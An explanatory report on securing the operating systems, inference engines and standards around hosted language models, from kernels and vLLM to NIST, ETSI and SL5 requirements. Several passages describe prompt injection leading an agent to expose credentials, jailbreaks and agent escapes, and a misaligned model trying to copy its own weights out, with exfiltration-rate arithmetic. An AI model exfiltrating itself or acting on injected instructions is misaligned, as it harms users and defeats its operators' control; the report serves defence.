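# Security requirements for operating systems and runtime environments that host large language models

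## The software that runs beneath a language model

A large language model is a set of learned numbers, called weights, that other software must load and compute with. Most of that software is standard server software, consisting of an operating system, usually Linux, with drivers, containers and network services on top. Security requirements for these layers set conditions that can be checked, such as who may log in, which version of a program is running or which files it may open. They matter because anyone who controls these layers can copy the model, alter it or read what people type into it.

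Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, distinguishes the model from the "LLM system", which is the model plus the ordinary components around it. The model has one input and one output, both of them bytes, so its attack surface is small. The surrounding components have a much larger one, and Red Hat advises analysts to study the whole system.

### Processes, root and the kernel

A process is a running program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process its own memory and keeps other processes out of it. To use a disk, a network card or a graphics processor (GPU), a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel for an operation such as opening a file. The kernel checks whether the user account behind the process has permission. The processor enforces these limits in hardware by running kernel code in a privileged mode that can access all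 memory and running everything else in user mode.

Root is the administrator's account on Linux. The kernel waives nearly all permission checks for root. Programs that root starts still run in user mode, but this does little to restrict root, because on an ordinarily configured machine root can load new code into the kernel.

A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine, with its own file tree, process list and network addresses. All containers on a host send their system calls to the same kernel, whereas a virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a program called the hypervisor. Code that exploits a serious kernel flaw from inside a container can therefore take over the host, but from inside a virtual machine it gains control of only the guest kernel and needs another flaw, in the hypervisor, to escape.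 Such flaws exist, and Baviskar, R and Nath (2026), in *From Hypervisor to Container*, rank escape from a virtual machine as the most severe threat in clouds shared by several customers, because one hypervisor runs all their virtual machines.

### One prompt, there and back

The inference engine is the program that loads the weights and computes answers. *Life of an inference request (vLLM V1)* (Yucesoy and Li, 2025) traces a single request through vLLM, a popular open-source engine. The prompt reaches the host as network packets. The kernel assembles them and delivers the request to the engine's API server, a process that handles web traffic. The API server checks the caller's key, if the operator has set one, and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that the model handles as numbers. It passes the tokens to a separate process, the engine core, whose scheduler determines what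 the GPU will work on next.

The scheduler mixes requests from different users in the same pass through the model. Yucesoy and Li give an example with three prompts of 3, 5 and 12 tokens and a limit of 10 tokens per pass. In the first pass, the scheduler can process the two shorter prompts in full and the first two tokens of the longest. In the second, it generates one new token for each of the other two users and processes eight of the long prompt's remaining ten tokens. It processes the last two in a third pass.

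Worker processes carry out the pass. vLLM assigns one worker to each GPU, according to its *Architecture Overview*, so a host with four GPUs typically runs six processes: an API server, an engine core and four workers. The workers load the weights and send instructions through the driver to the GPUs, which run the tokens of all users in the batch through the model's layers together. The GPUs keep intermediate results for every token in a region of memory called the KV cache so that they don't have to compute them again. The last layer produces probabilities for the next token. The engine picks a token, the API server turns it into text, and the kernel sends the text over the network. The loop then repeats for the following token.

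### What control of each layer gives an attacker

The inference engine is at the top of a software stack. Firmware is at the bottom, and above it is the kernel, which includes the GPU driver. The container runtime runs on the kernel and starts the container that holds the engine. An orchestrator manages many such hosts at once.

Firmware is the software in the machine's chips that starts the computer and loads the kernel. An attacker who alters it acts before the operating system's protections start, and keeps that access even after the owner reinstalls the operating system. GPUs also have privileged components. *GPUBreach* (2026), a study of attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, describes microcontrollers on the GPU that manage it together with the driver.

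All software above the kernel relies on it to keep processes, users and containers apart. Anyone who controls the kernel can read weights and prompts from the host's memory, take any key and falsify the logs. The exception is data inside trusted execution environments, which are hardware-protected areas whose contents the kernel cannot read.

The GPU driver runs in the same privileged mode and allocates the tables that determine which parts of GPU memory each process can access. *GPUBreach* investigated whether a malicious GPU program could bypass those tables to read other processes' memory, which on an inference host would include weights and KV caches, and whether it could then take over the host's kernel. Programs communicate with a driver through the ioctl system call, which carries a command number and a block of data whose meaning each driver defines. *The Linux IOCTL Census* (2026)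 decoded 1,289 of these command numbers in the Linux source and ranks the code that handles them among the kernel's broadest and least uniform local attack surfaces. The count excludes the commands in NVIDIA's driver because NVIDIA distributes it separately.

The container runtime determines what the processes in a container can see. To give a container access to a GPU, a low-level program named runC creates the container and runs an NVIDIA hook before starting it, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*. The hook reads the container's configuration file and calls another tool to add the specified GPUs. The GPU driver must already work on the host, according to *NVIDIA Container Runtime hook* in the manual for Sarus, another container system. All containers on a machine therefore depend on the same GPU driver, as well as the same kernel. The runtime usually has root privileges, so an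 attacker who controls it can start a container with access to the entire disk, and a flaw in it can let a process escape its container.

Kubernetes, the most common orchestrator, chooses which host runs each container, restarts containers that fail, and gives containers the passwords and keys they need. An attacker with full control of Kubernetes can run any container on any host in the cluster and read those passwords and keys without exploiting a kernel flaw.

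The inference engine keeps users' data separate within a batch. The kernel cannot enforce this separation because all the data belongs to the same few processes. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited a known flaw in older versions of vLLM to run their own code in the engine. They then replaced the function that looks up each request's part of the KV cache with one that always returned the first request's part. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, sent greetings at the same moment, both received a reply addressed to Alice. The attack did not require a fault in the kernel, the driver or the GPU.

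Users' data can mix even without an attacker. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) presents GRIEF, a testing tool that sends an engine many overlapping requests with controlled timing. GRIEF found 15 vulnerabilities in vLLM and a rival engine, SGLang, and the developers confirmed ten of them. In some failures, one request silently contaminated another even though no input was malformed.

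When a model is too large for one host, the operator must also protect the network between hosts. vLLM's *Security* warns that traffic between nodes is insecure by default and should be kept on an isolated network.

### The inference host and the execution host

An agent is a model that acts through tools, often by writing code that a machine then runs. The inference host holds the weights and runs the engine, while the execution host runs the code the model writes. People often confuse the two, but they need protection against different threats. The inference host has expensive GPUs, the prompts of many users and perhaps secret weights, but the model only produces text there. The execution host needs no GPU or weights. It holds a user's files and runs programs that often nobody has reviewed.

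The harness sits between them. It is the program that calls the model in a loop and passes its requests to tools. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design in which the company, which develops the Claude models, put the harness and the execution environment in one container. Code that Claude wrote ran beside access tokens for other services. To obtain the tokens, an attacker only had to plant instructions in text that Claude read (prompt injection) and get it to look at its own environment. Narrowing the tokens' permissions was an obvious remedy, but Anthropic objected that this relies on an assumption about what an increasingly capable model cannot do with a limited token.

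Anthropic instead moved the harness out of the container and kept credentials out of reach of the generated code. For many tools, a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the credentials from a vault and makes the call. Code in the sandbox can still push changes to a software repository, so the separation protects credentials better against theft than against misuse. The median wait for the model's first token also fell by roughly 60 percent, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container to start. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that a log kept outside the sandbox lets an operator reconstruct a whole run.

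One machine can be both the inference host and the execution host, as when someone runs an open model on a laptop with the engine llama.cpp and lets a coding agent edit files there. This is tolerable where the weights are public and the machine serves one person, who then risks mainly their own files and keys. A company with secret weights or several tenants has good reason to separate the two hosts, since code that broke out of the sandbox would otherwise be on the same machine as the weights and other people's prompts. The harness can share a machine with the engine more safely than with the generated code.

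### Assets and attackers

Attackers have four main targets on these hosts: the model's weights, users' data, credentials and computing time. The weights come first because anyone who copies them has a copy of the model. A thief can also rehearse attacks on the copy without rate limits or monitoring, according to *Runtime conventional security threats*, guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Someone who can change the weights can change how the model behaves. Prompts, outputs and user-supplied files are often confidential, and OWASP notes that input is unencrypted while the model processes it. Credentials can give an attacker access to other systems. Computing time costs money, and an attacker can steal it or deny it to paying users.

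Outsiders have only a network connection. Co-tenants legitimately use the same hardware or engine. Baviskar and colleagues cite an analysis of 185 vulnerability reports in which 86.5 percent of attacks on rented cloud infrastructure originated inside virtual machines. That figure comes from reported flaws, so it indicates where attacks can start more than how often they happen. Insiders hold valid accounts. Shi and colleagues, for example, consider a privileged administrator at an outsourced service who collects users' data for training.

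A model file can itself contain an attack. Early open models came as Python "pickle" files, which can execute commands when loaded. Red Hat describes safetensors, a safer format, as the current standard. Harmful model output may come from an error, from prompt injection or from the model's own behavior. OWASP distinguishes a jailbreak, in which a model produces output it was instructed to refuse, from an agent escape, in which an agent acts outside its permitted boundary. Infrastructure controls can stop an agent escape even after a jailbreak succeeds.

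| Attacker | Starting point | Host under threat | Assets most at risk | First barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Network connection | Mainly inference host | Computing time, prompts and outputs; weights after a break-in | Firewall, login checks, inference engine |
| Co-tenant | Container, virtual machine or request on shared hardware | Either | Prompts and outputs, weights, computing time | Kernel, GPU driver or hypervisor; the engine within a batch |
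| Insider | Valid account, sometimes root | Either | All four | Limits on each account; a trusted execution environment against root |
| Malicious model file | Inside the engine, at loading | Inference host | Credentials, prompts and outputs, computing time | File format and loader, then the container |
| Harmful model output | Code or commands that an agent runs | Execution host | Credentials, users' files, computing time | Sandbox |

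### CVE numbers and severity scores

A CVE is the public identifier of a known vulnerability, made up of a year and a serial number. The flaw that Shi and colleagues exploited is CVE-2025-24357. Vendors, administrators and scanning tools use the identifier to refer to the same flaw, but it doesn't indicate the flaw's severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, lists the ratings for versions 3 and 4 as Low for scores from 0.1 to 3.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical from 9.0 to 10.

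OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, gives a worked case. When vLLM ran across several hosts, the main one opened a communication socket on all its network interfaces. The flaw scores 7.5, and a string of abbreviations records why: an attacker can reach it over the network, with low complexity, no account and no action by a user; it costs no confidentiality and no integrity, but a high loss of availability. CVSS 3.1 turns each rating into a fixed weight and computes two parts:

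Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0)(1 − 0.56)] ≈ 3.60

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The sum is 7.48, which the rules round up to 7.5. The entry's summary is "Data exposure", but the score counts no loss of confidentiality. If the assessor had rated that loss high too, the formula would have given 9.1, which is Critical, so one judgement can move a flaw into another severity band. NIST states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", and the score does not reflect whether a given host runs the affected feature or whether anyone is attacking it.

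Independent scores have also become scarcer. NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions grew by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. Since April 15, 2026, it has analysed only those that meet its priority criteria, and it no longer routinely adds its own score where the submitter has given one. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by November 13, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another tracker's count. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searching and says attackers consistently exploit about 1.4 percent of CVEs. Google's researchers counted far fewer exploited flaws, 141 from January to August, as Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported.

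Totals for a single product also need care, because a high count can be a sign of thorough reporting. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, put Linux first among vendors for the first half of the year, with 2,308 CVEs. Jericho (2026), in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*, explains that the kernel team assigns identifiers freely, on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug".

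### How an inference host differs from a web server

An inference engine on a GPU cannot run without the GPU's driver, so the operator must let a large, network-facing program call privileged code directly. The operator of an ordinary web server, which has little need for specialized hardware, can block most programs from accessing device drivers.

vLLM, the program at the top of that path, is also young. Shi and colleagues counted 146,000 lines of code, 31 CVEs, and 7,500 changes in a year, or about 20 a day. vLLM loads 244 libraries and builds on PyTorch, a machine-learning framework with 2.4 million lines of code and 18 CVEs. TensorFlow, a framework of similar size, has 439 CVEs, though much of the difference is probably due to reporting habits. The pace of change is a more reliable warning sign than the CVE counts, because a review of one version soon covers software that is no longer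 in use.

A web server's most sensitive file may be a private key of a few kilobytes, which a dedicated chip can hold. By contrast, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up roughly 810 gigabytes, according to vLLM, spread over 16 GPUs at about 50 gigabytes each. All of it must be in working memory whenever the model generates a response. The size helps the defender a little, because copying the file out over a connection of one gigabit per second would take an hour and 48 minutes.

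Size also makes restarts slow and disruptive. Installing a new kernel or driver normally requires stopping the engine, which then has to load the weights again. At five gigabytes per second, reading 810 gigabytes takes 162 seconds, before any other preparation. The restart also erases the KV cache, conversations in progress break off or move to other machines, and the operator needs spare GPUs to handle requests in the meantime. Operators therefore have a reason to delay patches that a web server could apply in seconds.

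Security checks must also run quickly. According to Red Hat's *vLLM V1* (2025), one GPU pass of Llama-8B, a small model, can take as little as 5 milliseconds, so even a short delay on the CPU leaves the GPU idle. Shi and colleagues rejected conventional tracking of users' data on the GPU because it can make GPU programs three times slower. Their system encrypts each user's data so that the engine never handles it as plain text, and works out in advance how data moves through each GPU program. It reduced throughput by 4 to 10.7 percent, depending on the set-up.

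## What counts as a security requirement, and who sets them

A security requirement is a checkable statement of what must be true of a system. For example, an administrator can check "The inference engine does not run as root" by listing the host's processes and seeing which account the engine runs under. "The inference engine is secure" is too vague to be a requirement, because two competent people could inspect the same host and disagree about whether it is true.

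### Controls, baselines, overlays and guidance

A control is a measure that meets a requirement. If the requirement is that the engine must not run as root, an operator might add a line to the container's configuration that starts the engine under an ordinary account. Controls can also be organizational, such as a rule that a second administrator approves every change to that configuration.

NIST uses the word "control" differently, which causes confusion. It calls the entries in its catalogue, SP 800-53, "controls" but words them as instructions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reprints one entry, CM-7(5), which instructs an organization to identify its authorized programs, block all others, and review the list at a frequency the organization chooses. The frequency is a parameter, a blank in the text. Until someone fills it in, an auditor can't determine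 whether a yearly review is enough.

A baseline is a set of controls that every system of a given kind must have. NIST publishes security baselines for systems whose failure would cause low, moderate or high harm. An overlay adapts the catalogue or a baseline to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select and modify controls, add explanations for a specific application and set parameters.

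Guidance is advice that a reader can decline without breaking a rule. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse those logs. An operator who keeps complete logs but never reads them therefore still conforms on this point.

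A "shall" in a voluntary standard binds only those who have agreed to follow the standard, and a government can make advice compulsory by writing it into a contract, so the wording of a text doesn't determine whom it binds.

### Rewriting "harden the deployment environment"

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), published by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, advises organizations to harden the environment in which they deploy a model. It explains this as applying "existing security best practices", such as running models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, monitoring the network, and configuring firewalls with allow lists. The explanation uses the word "hardened" again and does not specify which hosts need which measures, so an auditor would have little basis for failing an operator.

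The firewall example is the easiest to make precise. An allow list sets out the connections that a firewall accepts, and the firewall rejects everything else. A checkable version might read:

> Every inference host that holds unpublished weights shall reject incoming network connections except those from addresses and to ports on an approved list. The operator shall review the list at least every 30 days.

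| Part | In this requirement | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Every inference host | The operator can protect one machine and stop there |
| Condition | The host holds unpublished weights | The rule also covers a laptop that runs an open model, and staff start asking for exemptions |
| Parameter | The approved list; 30 days | Any list will do, reviewed at any interval |
| Evidence | Firewall rules exported from each host; a test connection from an unlisted address, which the host rejects; a dated record of the last review | The auditor has only the operator's word |

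The test connection is the best of the three pieces of evidence, since a rule can be present in a file without being active.

The vLLM flaw described above left a socket open on every network interface. Under such a requirement, a firewall that admitted only the other inference hosts to that socket's port would have kept strangers out even before anyone discovered the flaw. But an operator whose approved list contained "any address, any port" would have met the same requirement and remained exposed. The parameter therefore needs its own limit, such as a rule that only the public API port may accept connections from outside the operator's network.

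Even then, the requirement covers only a small part of hardening. It doesn't stop a malicious request that arrives at a permitted port. Rewriting all of NSA's advice would take dozens of such statements, which is why catalogues like SP 800-53 are so long. NSA also had reason to stay general, since it was addressing organizations with very different equipment and enemies, and it told them to adapt the measures to their own circumstances. An operator can use its advice as a list of topics to write requirements for.

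### Who sets the rules, and whom they bind

NSA's guidance is not binding. It is for organizations that run other developers' models on their own premises or in a private cloud, not for those that only use a model hosted elsewhere. It dates from April 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. In May 2025, NSA and several of the same partners published *AI Data Security*, but it is more about the data used to train and operate AI systems than the host.

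NIST's catalogue has more force because US federal agencies have to use it. NIST is writing a series of overlays that adapt it to AI. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until October 20, 2026, when NIST renamed it following a September 29 executive order that directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, one of which is adapting and using a large language model. NIST has not yet listed a draft of the overlay for that use.

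NIST first aimed to issue a public draft covering one use of AI early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) released only an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures, and postponed the first full drafts to April to June. In October 2026, the project page still offered only the outline. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Organizations will be able to choose which of its suggestions to adopt.

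The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) divides an AI system into the model and an "infrastructure layer", meaning the computing, storage, network and services that host the model. The infrastructure layer needs an authorization to operate, in which a responsible official accepts the remaining risk. The model doesn't need this authorization, but it undergoes a security assessment, and the results go into the infrastructure layer's file.

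DoD describes its document as tailoring guidance and lets teams select the controls that suit them. Separate policy requires authorization for every system that the department operates or that contractors operate on its behalf. Under the guide, if a scan of the host finds a high or critical flaw, administrators continue hardening the host, and data scientists then retest the model in case the repair has changed how it works. If the flaw can't be repaired before deployment, the authorizing official must refuse authorization or justify the decision in a documented plan.

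Congress has ordered stricter rules for suppliers. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a provision of the annual defense law, requires the department to develop a security framework for AI and make its contractors follow it. The requirement covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the framework, once it exists, will become part of the department's procurement rules and its certification program for contractors. The law requires a progress update within 180 days but sets no deadline for the framework itself. Section 1512 requires a review of how the department secures its own AI. Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reported in August 2026 that the review was due to Congress by the end of that month.

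The British government published its voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, which has 13 principles, in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that April and adopted it as a European Standard in December. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026, to publish the standard and withdraw conflicting ones. This gives the text wider reach, but following it is still voluntary for companies. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which Sotiropoulos wrote for the UK government, gives examples of how to meet each provision but leaves the methods for verifying conformity to standards bodies. ETSI now has a separate specification for verifying conformity.

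The EU AI Act is binding law. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate", but the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. Signatories set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups.

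ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents its standard as support for the Act's cybersecurity provisions, particularly those on high-risk systems. Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are developing the standards that will underpin the Act, so a company that meets ETSI's standard can't assume it also complies with the law.

Industry groups also publish voluntary texts, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. In 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), an international body based in Geneva, issued AI-STR-03, a standard for the supply chain of large language models. It sorts requirements into network, system, platform, model and data layers, and the operating system falls into the system layer. Sorting by layer helps an administrator responsible for only one of them. ETSI's provisions instead follow the life of an AI system from design to disposal, and none is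 specific to the operating system.

### What the texts demand of the host

The table compares the texts that give the most detail on the host. One of them, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, is meant to defend against much more dangerous attackers than the others are.

| Text | Access control | Patching | Signing and integrity | Configuration | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2024 | Multifactor login; two-person control over access to weights | Follow hardware vendors' notices and apply patches | Signatures and checksums to confirm the origin of each file | Existing best practices; firewalls with allow lists | Hardened containers or virtual machines; a separate zone for stored weights |
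| NIST outline, 2026 (predictive AI) | Least privilege for users, services, models and pipelines | Mostly assumed from the moderate baseline; extra advice on vulnerability scanning | Integrity checks proposed | Extra advice on the baseline configuration | Process isolation and system partitioning proposed |
| ETSI, 2025 | Review access rules and choose "appropriate measures" | Developers provide patches "where possible" | Developers publish hashes (digital fingerprints) of model components | Assess risks whenever a setting changes | Separate environments for development and tuning |
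| DoD, 2025 | Least privilege; separation of duties | Repair flaws; justify any serious ones that remain | Integrity checks listed for development but not for deployed systems | The department's configuration guides, including those for the operating system | Protection of security functions and shared resources |
| SL5 draft, 2026 | Two people authorize operations on weights | Left largely to existing high-security baselines | Only approved, signed code runs beside the weights | Minimal software, with everything else blocked | No outside network; further isolation for weights |

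DoD's configuration guides are the most useful to an administrator because they list individual settings for a given operating system. ETSI's provisions are the easiest to satisfy with paperwork. For example, an operator who uses a poorly secured component must document why, assess the risk and add mitigating controls, but ETSI does not specify how strong those controls must be.

DoD's list for deployed systems also omits the integrity checks that it includes for development. This gap matters because an attacker who can replace the inference engine on a running host doesn't need to interfere with development. DoD tells teams to treat its lists as a starting point, so a careful team would also apply the checks in deployment, but a team that copied the list for deployed systems would miss them.

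### RAND's security levels

NIST's baselines depend on how much harm a failure would do. RAND, a US research organization, instead ranks protection by the attacker it should stop. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels and describes the scale of attack that corresponds to each.

| Level | Attack to withstand | Approximate scale |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
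| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

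The steps are uneven. The attacker's budget grows tenfold between SL3 and SL4 and a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5.

A security level is a goal that nobody can check directly. No auditor can stage a billion-dollar operation to see whether it fails, and years without a known theft might mean only that thefts went undetected. Thiergart and colleagues define SL5 cautiously, as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. To make the goal usable, someone has to translate it into requirements and argue that together they would stop the attacker.

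### The SL5 draft and its Weight Enclaves

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has begun that translation. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from leading AI companies. It wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, makes a similar case for a US national program that would give the country the option of SL5 in case it becomes strategically important.

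Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026. It is not binding and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialized chips. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research. They expect such a company to earn more by using its best models internally than by selling access to them, and states to try hard to steal or sabotage those models. The assets to protect include the weights, research that would help a rival build a similar model, and the models' inputs and outputs. A misaligned model that tries to copy itself out also counts as an insider threat. Version 0.1 has no measures specific to that threat, but Thiergart and colleagues expect defenses against states to cover much of it.

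The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53. It takes this form because many high-security organizations already use the catalogue, and because an overlay shows only what SL5 adds. Each entry reprints NIST's text, then fills in parameters or adds guidance. For instance, one NIST entry requires organizations to isolate components that support certain functions, with blanks for the components and the functions. The draft fills the first blank with "Weight Enclaves" and the second with training, inference and other work that needs direct access to the weights. Many blanks remain, including the review frequency in CM-7(5), so even at SL5 each operator chooses how often to review its list of authorized programs.

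The architecture has two layers. The outer one, the SL5 Network, can link several sites through encrypted lines but has no connection to any external network, so it cannot serve the public directly. The Weight Enclaves are inside it, each in a single building, and contain the machines that work with the weights. Only tested and signed code can run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. When a model designs an experiment, the resulting code runs in a confined environment outside the enclave, so the draft puts the inference host and the execution host on separate networks.

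A hardware limit on outgoing data is the last defense, and it works because weights are much larger than the answers a model produces. The draft gives no figure for the limit. At one megabit per second, for example, an enclave could send out roughly 20,000 words of text every second, but copying the 810 gigabytes of weights from the 405-billion-parameter model described above would take 75 days of continuous transmission.

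That delay would stop a thief in a hurry, but an SL5 attacker has years. The attacker could also shrink the weights first by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which would cut the time to about 19 days but somewhat reduce the model's quality. The operator would need a much lower limit, or monitoring good enough to notice unusual traffic within days. Thiergart and colleagues recommend adding monitoring and setting the limit according to the model's size and the expected attacker. They also acknowledge that the method fails if a model's outputs are not much smaller than its weights.

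Under the limit, enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly, so larger transfers between them have to travel on encrypted disks. Companies that spread one training run over several sites might have to stop doing so, which the paper lists as an open question. It also leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

### Are existing baselines enough?

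NSA and its partners wrote in 2024 that "AI systems are software systems." Many security professionals conclude from this that an organization that already follows a good baseline needs no special requirements for AI. For the host, they argue that the model runs on standard operating systems, drivers and network services, and that attackers reach it through the same routes as any other server, such as unpatched flaws and stolen passwords, which existing baselines already cover.

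The rule-makers mostly accept the first two premises. NIST holds that organizations can manage risks to AI with methods similar to those for any type of software. Congress wants the extra rules for defense contractors to suit all software where feasible, with specific parts for highly capable AI. NIST's January outline supports the premises more directly. It tailors 11 example controls for predictive AI by expanding the explanation of each. It also adjusts a parameter in one control, but it doesn't rewrite any of the instructions. The sample is small and concerns a simpler kind of AI, but it suggests that the catalogue's wording is general enough.

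However, none of these institutions concludes that existing baselines are enough. NSA added measures for model weights, and NIST's overlays would be unnecessary if the baselines needed no adaptation.

ETSI (2026) objects that AI is a distinct security challenge, with risks such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection that traditional software did not pose. These attacks target the model, and on an inference host, where the model only produces text, they leave the operating system's job unchanged. This is less true on an execution host, where prompt injection can turn a legitimate agent against its user. The kernel allows the agent's actions because its account has permission to take them. Least privilege still limits the damage, but operators need to know to give the agent its own narrow account instead of the user's. NIST's outline moves toward this by extending least privilege from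 people to "users, services, models, and pipelines".

The inference engine is a harder problem, because a baseline that demands separation between processes doesn't protect users who share one process. Databases that serve many customers from one process have the same problem. During the attack by Shi and colleagues, the host could have passed a check of process isolation while the inference engine failed to keep its users separate. An operator with several tenants therefore needs requirements for the engine as well as the operating system.

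The third premise is weakest where the weights are valuable. In its overlays, NIST assumes a moderate-impact system with the moderate baseline in place, and it has invited comments on that assumption. A company that expects an SL5 attacker could start from a stricter baseline, as Thiergart and colleagues plan to do, but they still needed to add enclaves, bandwidth limits and new demands on chips. They expressed nearly all of these additions through existing SP 800-53 entries. The main exception is secure building construction, for which they found no direct equivalent.

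The argument is therefore sound for the catalogue but not for the baselines drawn from it. A business that runs an open model for its own staff can rely on an ordinary baseline if it applies the controls thoroughly and gives any agents accounts with narrow permissions. A provider with many tenants also has to test how the engine separates them. A company with secret weights that a state would want has to choose stricter controls and parameters than those in the moderate baseline. NIST has not yet published a draft overlay for language models that would help with that choice.

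## Access control on the machines that hold the model

Access control determines who can do what on a computer system, in two steps. Authentication establishes who is making a request, for instance by checking a password or a cryptographic key. Authorization determines whether that person or program may do what they ask. An administrator who logs in to an inference host with a valid key has been authenticated but may still lack authorization to open the model's weights. Machines can authenticate too. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires the AI chips in a Weight Enclave to prove their identity to each other before they exchange data.

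A mistake in authentication can undo the limits on what each user may do. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a report by the security company Wiz on attacks against decoy servers, describes such a flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes an organization's requests on to models from many companies. When a login token failed authentication in the part of LiteLLM that connects agents to tools, LiteLLM treated the sender as a user without restrictions instead of rejecting the request, so any string of characters worked as a token.

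### How the kernel decides whether to open the weights file

Inside a host, the kernel doesn't ask for a password at every request. Each process carries the ID of a user account and of one or more groups, and the kernel bases its decisions on these. Suppose the inference engine runs under an account called `engine`, which belongs to a group called `weights`, and it asks to open this file for reading:

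`-r--r----- root weights model.safetensors`

The first dash marks an ordinary file. The next nine characters form three sets of three, which apply to the file's owner, its group and everyone else. Each set has a place for reading (r), writing (w) and executing (x), and a dash in any of these places means no permission. `engine` is not the owner but belongs to the group, so the kernel applies the second set and opens the file for reading. It would refuse a request to write.

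Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file can change its permissions at will. The engine's account should therefore not own the weights. If it did, code running in the engine could give itself permission to write to them.

Root is exempt from file permission checks. According to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, Linux has divided root's power into units called capabilities since version 2.2, so that an attacker who takes over a program with one or two of them can do less damage than with full root. A process with CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH can read the weights regardless of the file's permissions, and one with CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE can also write to them. CAP_SYS_PTRACE is just as dangerous because it lets a process read the memory of other processes, including an engine that is loading the weights. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations that the manual calls it "the new root".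 The engine needs none of these capabilities to open a file that its group can read.

Ordinary permissions have another weakness. As Red Hat's *Introduction* to SELinux points out, they depend only on user and group IDs, so they can't distinguish between two programs that run under the same account. Mandatory access control can. The administrator sets rules for the whole system, and the owner of a file can't override them. SELinux, the version on Red Hat's systems, gives every process and file a label. An operator might label the engine `engine_t` and the weights `weights_t`, then add this rule:

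`allow engine_t weights_t:file { open read getattr map };`

The SELinux rule follows the pattern of an example in an older Red Hat guide, naming the type of process, the type of file and the permitted actions. The action `getattr` reads details such as the file's size, and `map` makes the file's contents appear in the engine's memory, a method many loaders use to read weights. SELinux refuses anything that no rule allows.

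Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux* explains that the kernel checks SELinux rules only after ordinary permissions have allowed a request. If those permissions deny the request, SELinux logs nothing, so an SELinux log without denials doesn't prove that nobody tried to open the model weights.

AppArmor, the usual choice on Ubuntu, identifies files by their path instead of a label. A profile for the engine might contain the line `/srv/models/** r,`, which lets the engine read everything under that directory. Such profiles are easier to write, but one file can have several paths, for example when a container runtime mounts a host directory inside a container. Red Hat cites this as a reason to prefer labels. AppArmor also doesn't restrict a program that has no profile.

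The table applies the checks on a Red Hat system to six requests. The web server is another program on the same host.

| Request | Ordinary permissions | SELinux | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine reads the weights | The group can read | A rule allows it | File opens |
| The engine tries to overwrite the weights | The group can't write, and the engine has no capability to override this | Not consulted | Refused |
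| A web server under its own account reads the weights | Everyone else has no access | Not consulted | Refused |
| A web server running as root reads the weights | Root can read | No rule covers web servers and weights | Refused |
| An administrator reads them from a root login | Root can read | The default policy barely restricts administrators | File opens |
| An attacker's code inside the engine reads the weights | The group can read | A rule allows it | File opens |

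SELinux changes the outcome only for the web server that runs as root. It can also restrict administrators if the operator configures it to. However, an unrestricted root user can switch SELinux to a mode that logs violations without blocking them.

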